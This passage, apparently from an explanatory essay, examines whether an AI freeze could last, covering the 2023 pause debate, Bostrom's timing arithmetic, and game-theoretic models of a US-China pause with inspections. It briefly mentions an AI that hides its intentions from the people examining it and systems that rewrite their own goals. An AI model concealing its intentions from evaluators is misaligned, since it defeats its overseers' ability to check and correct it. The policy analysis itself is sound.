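# Whether rival states and open-weight AI models would keep an AI freeze from lasting

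## The claim that no AI freeze could last

A halt to the development of more capable artificial intelligence is an AI pause if its supporters mean to end it one day, and an AI freeze if it has no fixed end date. Both ideas drew wide attention in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Thousands of scientists, executives and other public figures signed it, but the companies carried on. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow itself down. Beijing dismissed his plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

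Much of the argument over an AI freeze concerns how long it would last. Some people who want AI to advance, and some who think it dangerous, fear that a temporary halt would become permanent. Humanity would then lose whatever AI might have brought, such as new medicines, wealth and longer lives. A common answer is that no halt could last that long, because China or another rival would keep building and because training gets cheaper every year. If so, a permanent ban is not a concern, but a halt that fails abroad may still badly hurt the country that started it.

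### How a short halt could turn into a long one

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics and forecasting of AI, set out the fear in detail in 2023, in an online debate about pausing AI that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted. He saw three routes to a freeze. Governments could pass an outright ban, as many have on human cloning. They could declare a pause and keep extending it, as Germany did after 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became a complete phase-out. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build anything new, much as American regulators did with nuclear plants.

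Barnett expected a freeze to be extended by default. If the law let training resume once a company proved that its next system was safe, the company would have to rule out the danger that most worries safety researchers, an AI that hides its intentions from the people examining it. Nobody has a test that can do this. Barnett doubted that any company could meet the standard in six months, and thought that even decades might not be enough. Meanwhile, people with different motives, such as fear for their jobs or a preference for the status quo, could take over the campaign and keep the freeze going.

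The chips give a further reason. Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running AI, and engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A pause on training does not stop chipmakers from improving their products. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the same debate, took the price-performance of graphics chips to double every two and a half years. Ten years then bring four doublings, so that the same money buys sixteen times as much compute, and twenty years bring eight, a factor of 256. The unused capacity that piles up in this way is a compute overhang. On the day the pause ends companies can use all of it at once, and capability jumps where it would otherwise have climbed. People usually raise the overhang to show that pauses end badly. Barnett drew a different lesson from it: a government that foresees the jump will hesitate to lift the pause,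 and will have more cause to hesitate with every year that passes. (How large the overhang would grow is open to doubt. Chipmakers improve chips because customers buy them, and a long halt to training would take away some of the customers.)

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) adds a psychological mechanism that could prolong a delay. People discount the next few minutes far more steeply than the distant future, which is why someone who has resolved to swim balks at the cold water. Officials who reach the date for launching a powerful AI may likewise put it off, and do so again at each new date. Delays could also continue without this inconsistency. If the people who decide are always in decent health and not yet old, waiting a few decades suits them, and by the time those decades have passed, new people with their own reasons to wait have replaced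 them.

Barnett put the chance of a freeze at between 10% and 50%. The figure covers legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation, and that have no fixed or predictable expiry date. He said they need not last forever. By advanced AI he meant systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost under $25 for each hour of thinking. A law that delayed such systems from 2035 to 2046 and then lapsed would count, provided nobody had known in advance when it would lapse. He also mentioned the possibility that humanity never builds AI at all, but did not find it particularly plausible.

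Three years later, no government has imposed anything of the kind, so the estimate remains untested. Companies imposed the 2026 halts on themselves. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, and would extend the delay if its progress on security fell short by then, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued. This is a small-scale version of Barnett's second route, but it differs importantly because Anthropic loses money with every extension, whereas a regulator would not.

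### Alexander's reassurance

The best-known argument that a freeze would not last comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who partly favored one. His *Pause For Thought*, published on Astral Codex Ten, surveyed the 2023 debate. The participants disagreed about what a pause was but roughly agreed on what a successful one would need. Governments would ban the training of frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time. The obvious way to do this is a compute cap, a legal limit on the floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one model. The participants' usual example was the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Governments would enforce the cap at home by tracking high-performance chips and abroad by refusing to sell them to countries that did not join.

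Alexander sorted the proposals by how drastic they were. Some people wanted an immediate pause of a few months. Others wanted to save a pause until just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have the best systems to study. A third group wanted a halt until an agency could approve frontier models one by one, as the FDA approves drugs. Only the most drastic proposal, a total stop, was a freeze by design, though he noted that a cautious enough agency might have much the same effect. David Manheim, who argued for the agency, was surprised that a fair number of people wanted to go even further and return AI to its state before GPT-4. That would be a rollback, which removes capabilities people already have and is much harder than a freeze.

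Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that a total stop is hard to imagine working for more than a few years. A state that had not joined the agreement would go on building AI. Export controls would slow it only until its own chips were good enough, and sabotage of the kind Israel has used against Iran's nuclear programme risks a wider conflict when great powers try it on each other. Researchers also improve algorithmic efficiency every year, reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. Even if governments banned every computer bigger than a laptop, somebody would eventually learn to train a leading system on laptops, which would also be getting faster. Regulators would then have to restrict people to ever more primitive machines (Alexander imagined MS-DOS computers from 1990, then punch cards) or accept that AI was coming. Open-weight models make the regulators' job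 harder still, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone with the hardware to run and modify, and a freeze on new training would not remove the copies already downloaded.

He tried to put dates on this with an online tool that forecasts the singularity, the point at which AI sets off runaway technological change. The tool gave 2040. When he changed its settings to severely restrict everyone's compute, the latest date he could get was 2070, a delay of thirty years. This is a rough exercise that shows how much one model's forecast can change, and the model leaves out treaties, parliaments and lawsuits, which might cause further delay. The 2040 baseline is also dated. According to *Full speed ahead!*, a critical essay by the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" perhaps as soon as late 2026 and perhaps a few years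 later. If the baseline is instead the end of the 2020s, restrictions on compute would begin when AI was already far more capable and less was left to discover, so they might not cause a thirty-year delay.

The claim that an AI freeze must end by 2070 "somewhat" reassured Alexander. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but he thought a future with no AI at all was worse, with a better than even chance that within a century people would be dead, most likely from engineered diseases, or sliding into poverty and misrule. A freeze that ended by 2070 would avoid most of that. He still had doubts because of how California restricts housing. A century ago, he thought, people would have said that only a ruthlessly competent police state could stop Californians from building houses, but California has come close with ordinary planning rules.

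Barnett replied to Alexander by email that Americans of the 1920s would not have been so surprised, since the Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926 and its opponents feared more or less what followed. He added that housing restrictions can tolerate exceptions, but a ban on AI in the United States achieves little if somebody can train the system in Switzerland. Alexander conceded part of this. When he reasoned about the mechanics, he still concluded that rules could not hold AI back for decades, but given how often governments kill things off merely by making them tiresome, he thought "maybe". He could picture regulation slowing chips and algorithms so much that AI never reaches the laptop stage, and he thought this more likely than a global police state.

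After the debate, Manheim was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, which is close to Barnett's threshold. He was quite unconvinced that governments would keep a policy indefinitely once everyone agreed it had become pointless.

### Barnett's dilemma

Alexander took the pressures on a freeze as good news. Barnett used them to build a dilemma, which begins with tax havens. Governments broadly want to tax capital at a decent rate, but any country that sets a low rate draws capital away from the rest, and several international efforts to close the havens have failed. A country that broke an AI freeze would gain far more. Software that can stand in for human workers is in effect an enormous addition to the labour force, and Barnett thought that a country which built it while the others abstained might be richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.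 If governments cannot resist setting low tax rates, they are unlikely to keep to an AI freeze for long.

Breaking a freeze also gets cheaper over time. Barnett estimated, based on how much computation a human brain performs, that 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train a system of human ability. That much compute cost about $1 million in 2023. Computing has halved in price every two to three years since 1945, so if an international ban on chipmaking made it eleven times as expensive, three and a half halvings, or roughly a decade, would undo the increase. Small teams work on better algorithms without needing factories and publish the results, and stopping them would mean policing what scientists write to one another.

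A freeze that must hold for more than a few decades therefore needs an authority that can deter violations everywhere and monitor cheap computers and ordinary speech. Barnett concluded that this authority would plausibly have to be a global police state, and that creating it might involve war with countries that refused to join. He called the conclusion uncertain, and he did not accuse pause advocates of wanting this.

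Bostrom had already described such a world in presenting his Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the idea that technology may one day let small groups devastate civilisation, and that the present international order could not stop them. In one vignette, everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the feed in real time, and officers in monitoring stations decide whether to question the wearer or send a police unit. Bostrom had cheap weapons of mass destruction in mind. Barnett adds that AI which anyone can train on cheap hardware would need the same surveillance.

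Alexander thought the fear of world dictatorship was silly. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that global treaties fail because countries do not sign them or because they do not work, and gave the Kyoto climate treaty as an example. In his view, plenty of ordinary people dislike AI enough to support a ban on giant training runs, but they would stop supporting it once it reached their laptops and gaming machines. They would certainly not hand their country's sovereignty to the United Nations for it. Manheim argued more mildly that most treaties do some good without achieving all their goals, and that none so far has led to global tyranny.

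Alexander has the stronger argument that a freeze would more likely lapse than lead to tyranny. Barnett showed what a very long freeze would require, but a government unwilling to go that far could let the freeze lapse. Tyranny would follow only if governments preferred it to giving up the freeze. Alexander did allow that if an AI did something monstrous, such as launching nuclear weapons, every government might overreact at once and drift towards a police state.

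Belrose forecast how a pause would fail, assuming that some Western countries would pause while others went on. Astral Codex Ten reprinted her list of consequences. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, and the least cautious researchers would go to work for foreign firms, often without leaving home. Companies would build models that avoided the legal definition of a frontier system. Governments outside the pause would spend heavily to get ahead. Enforcement would get harder each year as hardware shrank, and the debate over when to resume would become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research. As the non-signatories caught up, pressure to lift the pause all at once would peak, just when the overhang was largest.

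No Western country has paused, so the forecast as a whole remains untested. Amodei accepts the part about the deadline, writing in 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. However, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers trail by six or seven months and would trail by thirteen or fourteen if they could not follow closely behind American work, which suggests that an American slowdown would slow them as well.

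### Whether a freeze can be both unenforceable and permanent

Opponents of a pause often object both that nobody could enforce it and that it would never end. These objections seem to contradict each other, because a pause that nobody could enforce would collapse rather than become permanent.

Belrose dealt with this by calling her opposition disjunctive. She thinks an effective global pause is unlikely to happen, and that it would do more harm than good if it did. These claims are consistent, but their probabilities are linked. Someone who is 90% sure that any worldwide freeze would break down within a generation can give at most a 10% chance to one that lasts longer, and should fear a permanent ban correspondingly less.

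Both objections can be fully right if they apply to different places. Unilateral restraint means that one country or company stops while its rivals go on. If the United States banned frontier training and China did not, the ban would fail in its purpose but could still stay in American law for decades. It might not last that long, though. Californians put up with a housing shortage because no rival state gains power over them by building more, whereas China could gain power over the United States by continuing to train models. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant in the 2023 debate, wrote in an email to Alexander that the United States might notice China catching up, end the pause early and release the overhang at the worst moment. In that case the ban would be short, but the United States' loss of position might last.

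The objections are also consistent with each other if all the great powers join. A mutual freeze is a halt that the leading AI powers, at least the United States and China, all accept. Such a freeze could last a very long time without perfect or permanent enforcement, because the states left outside might lack the chips and researchers to go far alone. Bostrom writes that competition among several actors would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about a single dominant actor, or a coordinated international body with wide discretion over timing. An agreement good enough to stop the race would also remove the competitive pressure that ends pauses. The claim that no freeze could last is therefore most reassuring about a freeze in one country, which hardly any pause advocate wants, and least reassuring about a mutual one.

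### Thirty years for people now alive

A freeze that isn't permanent could still be long. If Alexander's tool was right, a freeze could delay AI from 2040 to 2070, and someone who is sixty today would probably not live to see the end of it. How much that matters depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, which considers only the people who exist now, a thirty-year delay can be nearly as bad as a permanent one. On an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later, a thirty-year delay is a small loss compared with the immense loss from a permanent ban.

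Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cut mortality to that of a healthy twenty-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. In his simplest timing model the expected remaining years of life, if the launch comes after t years, are

E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − P(t)) × 1,400

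The first term is the number of years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch does not kill everyone, times the 1,400 years. P(t) is the risk of catastrophe at launch, which falls as safety work proceeds.

Now suppose superintelligence is available today and a thirty-year freeze would make it perfectly safe. For the freeze, the formula gives about 21 years of waiting plus 47% of 1,400 years, or 682 years. Launching at once gives 1,400 years times the chance of surviving the launch. The freeze therefore gives more years only if an immediate launch has more than a 51% chance of killing everyone. If future years are discounted at 3% a year, Bostrom's middle rate, the threshold drops to about 36%.

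These thresholds are too high because the model gives a toddler and an eighty-year-old the same yearly risk of death, so in the model more than half of the people now alive would die during the freeze. Bostrom also cites the actual toll of 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to about 1.9 billion over thirty years, closer to a quarter of the present population. With a quarter dying, the undiscounted threshold is roughly 23%, still just above Alexander's 20% chance of disaster. These results depend on a life expectancy of 1,400 years, so the case against delay is much weaker for a reader who doubts that superintelligence would abolish ageing.

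Bostrom concludes that the best policy for many settings is to move quickly to the point where such a system exists, then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully, while researchers study the system itself. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early, so that people think it pointless and refuse a later one that they need. It could exempt the military and push the work into secrecy. It could drive research to less scrupulous developers, or into covert projects that a country hides from an agreement's inspectors. It could last only until superintelligence runs on consumer hardware, when nobody can govern it. And a halt that politicians presented as brief could become what he calls "a de facto permaban".

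He thinks the last danger depends on who pauses. A developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions runs little risk, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. He notes that any such lead in 2026 is a few months. A government moratorium can last too long, especially if a political movement has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A tightly enforced international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. If enforcement is loose, development continues in the least cooperative states. Barnett's dilemma applies here too, with a limited way out. If the United States and China were level, they might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest computing centres were idle.

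Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's whole approach because it leaves out future generations, which Bostrom's earlier work did so much to bring to people's attention, and says nothing about consent. Haggstrom thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a small risk that everyone dies in 2030, and that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes that risk. Bostrom does say plainly that he leaves the impersonal perspective for later and that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, but Haggstrom calls this a way of keeping deniability. His criticism doesn't undermine Bostrom's arithmetic, but that arithmetic can only show what serves living people's own survival, and many of them care about more than that.

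### Inevitability, China and the mutual halt

Barnett's emphasis has since changed, and by October 2025 he was writing for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its path, but bans "only delay the inevitable". They argue that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind the rest. They also think full automation is desirable and that people should hasten it, which makes them accelerationists, people who want AI development to go on as fast as possible or faster than now. On this view a permanent ban is hardly a danger, because a ban only delays AI while the country that adopts it falls behind. This is consistent with Barnett's earlier 10–50%, which was a forecast of long delay, but an accelerationist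 who believes in inevitability cannot also rely much on the fear of permanent stagnation. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects the premise of inevitability and argues that societies can still choose which technologies to develop first.

American politicians make this argument by pointing to China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that the US could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported the remark, citing Reuters. The same argument could be made however large the American lead became. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian says she asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will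 become a standing objection to any limit on speed, whatever the measurements show.

Pause advocates reply that this argument attacks a proposal they have not made. Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, is an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a treaty with China and the other keeps denouncing a unilateral pause. Alexander quotes PauseAI, the largest activist group in the field, which asks for an international treaty that China must also sign. He also quotes David Krueger, a speaker at the protests, who proposes a conditional agreement among company leaders, then one between the United States and China, then one that includes the rest of the world. In the dialogue, the speaker in favour of a pause wants both countries to stop training new systems while people keep using existing ones, and to agree beforehand on what would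 trigger and end the halt. Alexander says almost nobody wants the United States to stop alone. That is true of a halt but less true of a slowdown, since ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement.

Whether China would sign is the harder question, and recent signs are discouraging. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, senior Chinese advisers rejected the American executives' calls to slow down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. The advisers' statements do not bind their government, though, and Alexander argued in 2023 that a refusal today is no reason to put off talks, because a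 country can negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough others do. The American and Chinese governments have at least announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, though Free Press Journal describes the current status of both as unclear.

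## Models of a pause between rivals

If China did sign an agreement, both governments would still have to keep deciding whether to honor it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes this problem using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled an AI pause between a leading country and a follower, either of which could restart in secret. Gan wanted to know how long both would keep their word, and whether that was long enough for Plan A, a proposed five-year pause between the United States and China.

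### Why both countries race when nobody checks

In the game each country either pauses or advances, and each outcome has a payoff, a number for how much the country values it.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Each country is assumed to value survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and to expect half of that control unless one country advances alone. The assumed probability of an AI catastrophe, which would destroy both values, is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that advances alone takes all the control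 and gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, while the country that paused gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

If neither country can see what the other is doing, the leader does better by advancing, whatever the follower does. It gets 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the follower pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the follower advances. The follower faces the same choice, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although they would have gotten 2.5 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

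American politicians who say that the United States cannot stop while China goes on are describing the table's lowest payoff, the 0.6 a country gets by pausing alone. A unilateral pause also doesn't last, because the country that paused can raise its payoff to 1.0 by starting again. But in the same table both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, which is why pause advocates ask for a treaty. Promises alone will not secure a mutual pause, because a country that believed its rival's promise would gain 0.7 by breaking its own.

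### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

The harm from a broken promise to pause depends on how quickly the cheater can catch up. The catch-up time is the number of months the leader could make no progress and still be ahead. It is usually longer than the lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, because diffusion slows as the follower gets closer. Diffusion is what the follower learns from the leader's published, copied or leaked work, and it adds to the follower's own research. As the gap narrows, less remains to copy.

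Gan measures capability on a scale that runs from 0, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Let G be the gap between the two countries on this scale, a the follower's own research speed, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader stops, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −a − δG

Own research takes a fixed amount off the gap every month, and diffusion takes a fixed share of whatever is left. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, then after t months it is

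G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, it was moving at a + δG₀ a month, so its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves an expression that contains only u:

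T*/lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

Without diffusion, a leader that stops with a six-month lead loses it in six months. The more the follower depends on diffusion from the leader, the longer a lead of the same length lasts.

A follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up has a ratio of 2, which makes u about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress at the start, and closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. After six months the follower has closed about 69% of the gap, whereas at its original speed it would have closed all of it. The remaining 31% takes another six months because the follower gradually slows to a fifth of its starting speed.

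Gan calculated the 80% rather than measuring it. He assumed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve, then solved for u. Both assumptions are judgments from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The same method gives a diffusion share of 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead, so an error of two months in the lead changes the estimate considerably. In a fuller version, where research speeds up as computing power grows and models improve, the share for a six-month lead is 81%. At equal capability, the follower's own research would run at 13% of the leader's pace.

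A leader could use those twelve months for safety research. In Gan's simulations, an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, but that figure follows from a pessimistic scenario and is not an estimate of the actual risk. The probability falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for twelve months to do safety research, and to 27% if both countries pause. A partner therefore adds very little in the first year. It matters more afterwards, because a leader that keeps pausing alone loses its lead. Two countries can pause together for 24 months, which lowers the probability to 7%.

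All of these figures depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale can protect everyone from the other country's AI. If the trailing country goes on developing and can still cause a disaster, a 24-month mutual pause leaves the probability at 79%, and the year-long unilateral pause leaves it at 94%. The benefit of a pause depends more on this assumption than on whether one or both countries take part.

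A leader could also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in the calibration takes less than 1% of the leader's compute, against 50% at full speed. But at that pace the follower ends up directly behind, and the leader has no time to react. Some domestic safety rules do harm when a rival is racing. A monthly ceiling on risk slows the leader late, when its systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up, which raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97% in the simulation.

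### Why a mutual pause has a clock

During a mutual pause, both countries stop work on capability and continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same, but the time needed to close it shrinks. Gan assumes that the stock of AI computers keeps doubling every six months, while research capacity doubles only every year because extra compute brings diminishing returns. A covert project that starts late in the pause begins with the same models as one that starts early, but with far more chips. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

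The leader's response window shrinks with it. This window is the catch-up time minus however long the leader takes to restart once it knows about the breach. Inspectors may or may not find the covert project within the window. If they make findings at an average rate of m a month, the chance that they catch a cheat within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). When they do, the other country restarts, and the cheat gets the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise it gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

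e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At that level inspectors have a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time.

The two governments must also be willing to pay for the inspectors. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Gan put the cost at 27 for each unit of m, so they will pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The window must then be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months long, and catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. At month 18, a country that keeps to the pause still gets 1.04 after paying for the inspections, slightly more than the 1.0 from a race. At month 24 it would get 0.70, so both countries would rather race.

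Deterrence in this example is weak. A breakout at the threshold still succeeds 68% of the time, and a country holds back only because its average payoff from cheating is no better than 2.5. A government that wanted breakouts to fail nine times in ten would need about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, which would cost 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it. Racing also remains an equilibrium even when the inspectors are affordable, because each country will cheat if it expects the other to. The mathematics can therefore show that a pause could hold, but not that the two governments would settle on it.

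Falling catch-up time matters more for a freeze than for a pause, because a freeze has no planned end. Catch-up time keeps falling towards zero as long as the follower's research capacity grows, so every mutual freeze in the model eventually breaks down if payoffs and inspection costs stay constant. Plan A would need 60 months. The proof relies on growing capacity, though, so a treaty that stopped the stock of AI chips from growing would also stop catch-up time from falling. Such a treaty would restrict much more than the training of new models.

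### What moves the date

The month 18.9 result comes from one set of inputs. The table gives the last month in which both countries would keep to a planned 36-month pause if one of Gan's inputs changes.

| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never starts |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
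| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader expects 60% of control after a race | 2.9 |
| Follower, still six months behind, has the leader's compute | never starts |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Halving the cost of inspection effectively preserves the whole pause, because a breakout after month 31.8 would fail anyway: the follower could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. Safety research helps by changing the payoffs. If the treaty commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, the simulated risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Gan applied the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raised the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries are then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for inspectors, so a window of 5.44 months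 is enough, although the catch-up time does not change.

An agreement between nearly equal rivals is much harder to keep. A follower with as many computers as the leader depends on its own research, which does not slow down as it catches up, so it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example. If the two countries are level, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day, and only perfect inspection deters it. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is useless. The pause holds until month 12.4 if a lead must reach twelve months to be decisive, but it never starts if six months is enough.

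American export controls that slow China's own research lengthen the window, as does better security against copying. But if the controls push China to build up its own chip industry and research, China will depend less on diffusion, and an agreement will be harder to keep when the two governments want one.

### What the numbers rest on

Gan says he had no evidence to guide the values he gave to survival and control, and he calls the dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He took the lag and the catch-up time from other people's judgments. The model leaves out false alarms and any renegotiation as the date approaches. In practice, governments could renew an agreement for short periods, which might make it easier to keep, since a government that broke it would lose future renewals. They could also cut their spending on chips during a pause, which would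 push the date back.

The game also assumes lower risks than the simulation. When Gan uses the simulated risks in the game, a race at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, so the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to respond is then not credible, and inspectors cannot deter anyone. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement holds until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the threat works at once, but a pause brings so little benefit that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The window still shrinks as compute grows in both cases, but the date it closes changes.

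The game's most damaging limit is that it treats a country that passes the paused frontier as having won the strategic contest. In Gan's own calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out the full 36 months still loses the race. The leader restarts on schedule, does research much faster, and reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. If only the finish matters, a follower's breakout is not decisive, and the payoff of 3.2 is wrong for it. The game describes countries for which a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because they could use it to attack or coerce the other before either side finishes. Whether a lead of a few months in AI can be used this way is an open question, and much of the fear about non-signatories depends on the answer.

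### What inspection reveals

Gan's model counts inspectors only as an expense, but in other models the information they gather is itself a danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winning team's safety level. The model also includes enmity between teams, which is 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster and 0 if nobody minds who wins.

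In a model of two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1 and maximum enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The risk rises to 67% if each team knows only its own capability, and is the same if both capabilities are public. A team that finds a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When capabilities are public and the leading team is ahead by 0.1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which makes the risk of disaster 90%. With enmity halved, the overall risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 56% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both are public.

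The best score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by adding a measure of decisiveness, which governs how reliably a small lead turns into victory. In their formula, a country that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 98% of the time when it is 20. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, because countries that discover they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when races are highly decisive, because countries that discover they are close then give up safety to win.

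The atomic bomb project illustrates the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. American officials did not know how far Germany had got, which is partly why they favoured speed when the physicist Edward Teller urged a delay for more safety calculations. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Neither model includes an agreement to stop, but both are relevant to one. A treaty that made each side declare its chips and open its data centres to inspection would also show each side how close the other is. If the treaty broke down when the countries were nearly level, they would probably race less carefully than countries that had never inspected each other. This danger depends on enmity and decisiveness both being high, and Armstrong and colleagues assume that decisiveness is total.

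*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a deal between one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. If the first state cheats, the second may detect it and can respond with war or an arms race. The deal needs enough transparency to show that the first state is complying, but not so much that it threatens that state's security. Inspectors who can confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack the base. No deal is possible when the inspections needed to reassure one side would expose the other too much.

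Their surprising result is that two states can always reach a deal if inspections reveal nothing except whether each is complying, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. Under perfect inspection, the monitoring state is no worse off than without a deal, because it would see rearmament at once and its response would be no slower. Both sides also save the cost of arming, and the monitoring state can use part of its saving to reward the other for complying. Gan is more pessimistic about near equals because in his model inspections are expensive and countries cannot pay each other. If the United States could offer China something valuable for staying in a pause, month 18.9 would no longer be a firm limit.

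Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on disputes that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore failed to reassure other states, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it did not trust Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own, and the two sides accepted inspectors only in the rare cases where they thought inspections would reveal little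 else.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the danger is mildest when the activity is large, slow and hard to disguise, as with plants that make nuclear fuel, and most severe when it is small, quick and similar to civilian work. AI seems to fall between these cases. A big data centre is as conspicuous as an enrichment plant, but what runs inside it is much less conspicuous, because a forbidden training run and a permitted one use the same chips. The building may also hold the model's parameters, customers' data and the work of intelligence agencies, all of which an inspector might see. Coe and Vaynman also expect the danger to be greater for a state that conceals most of its affairs, which suggests that Beijing would find inspections harder to accept than Washington would.

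### Whether regret rules out any pause

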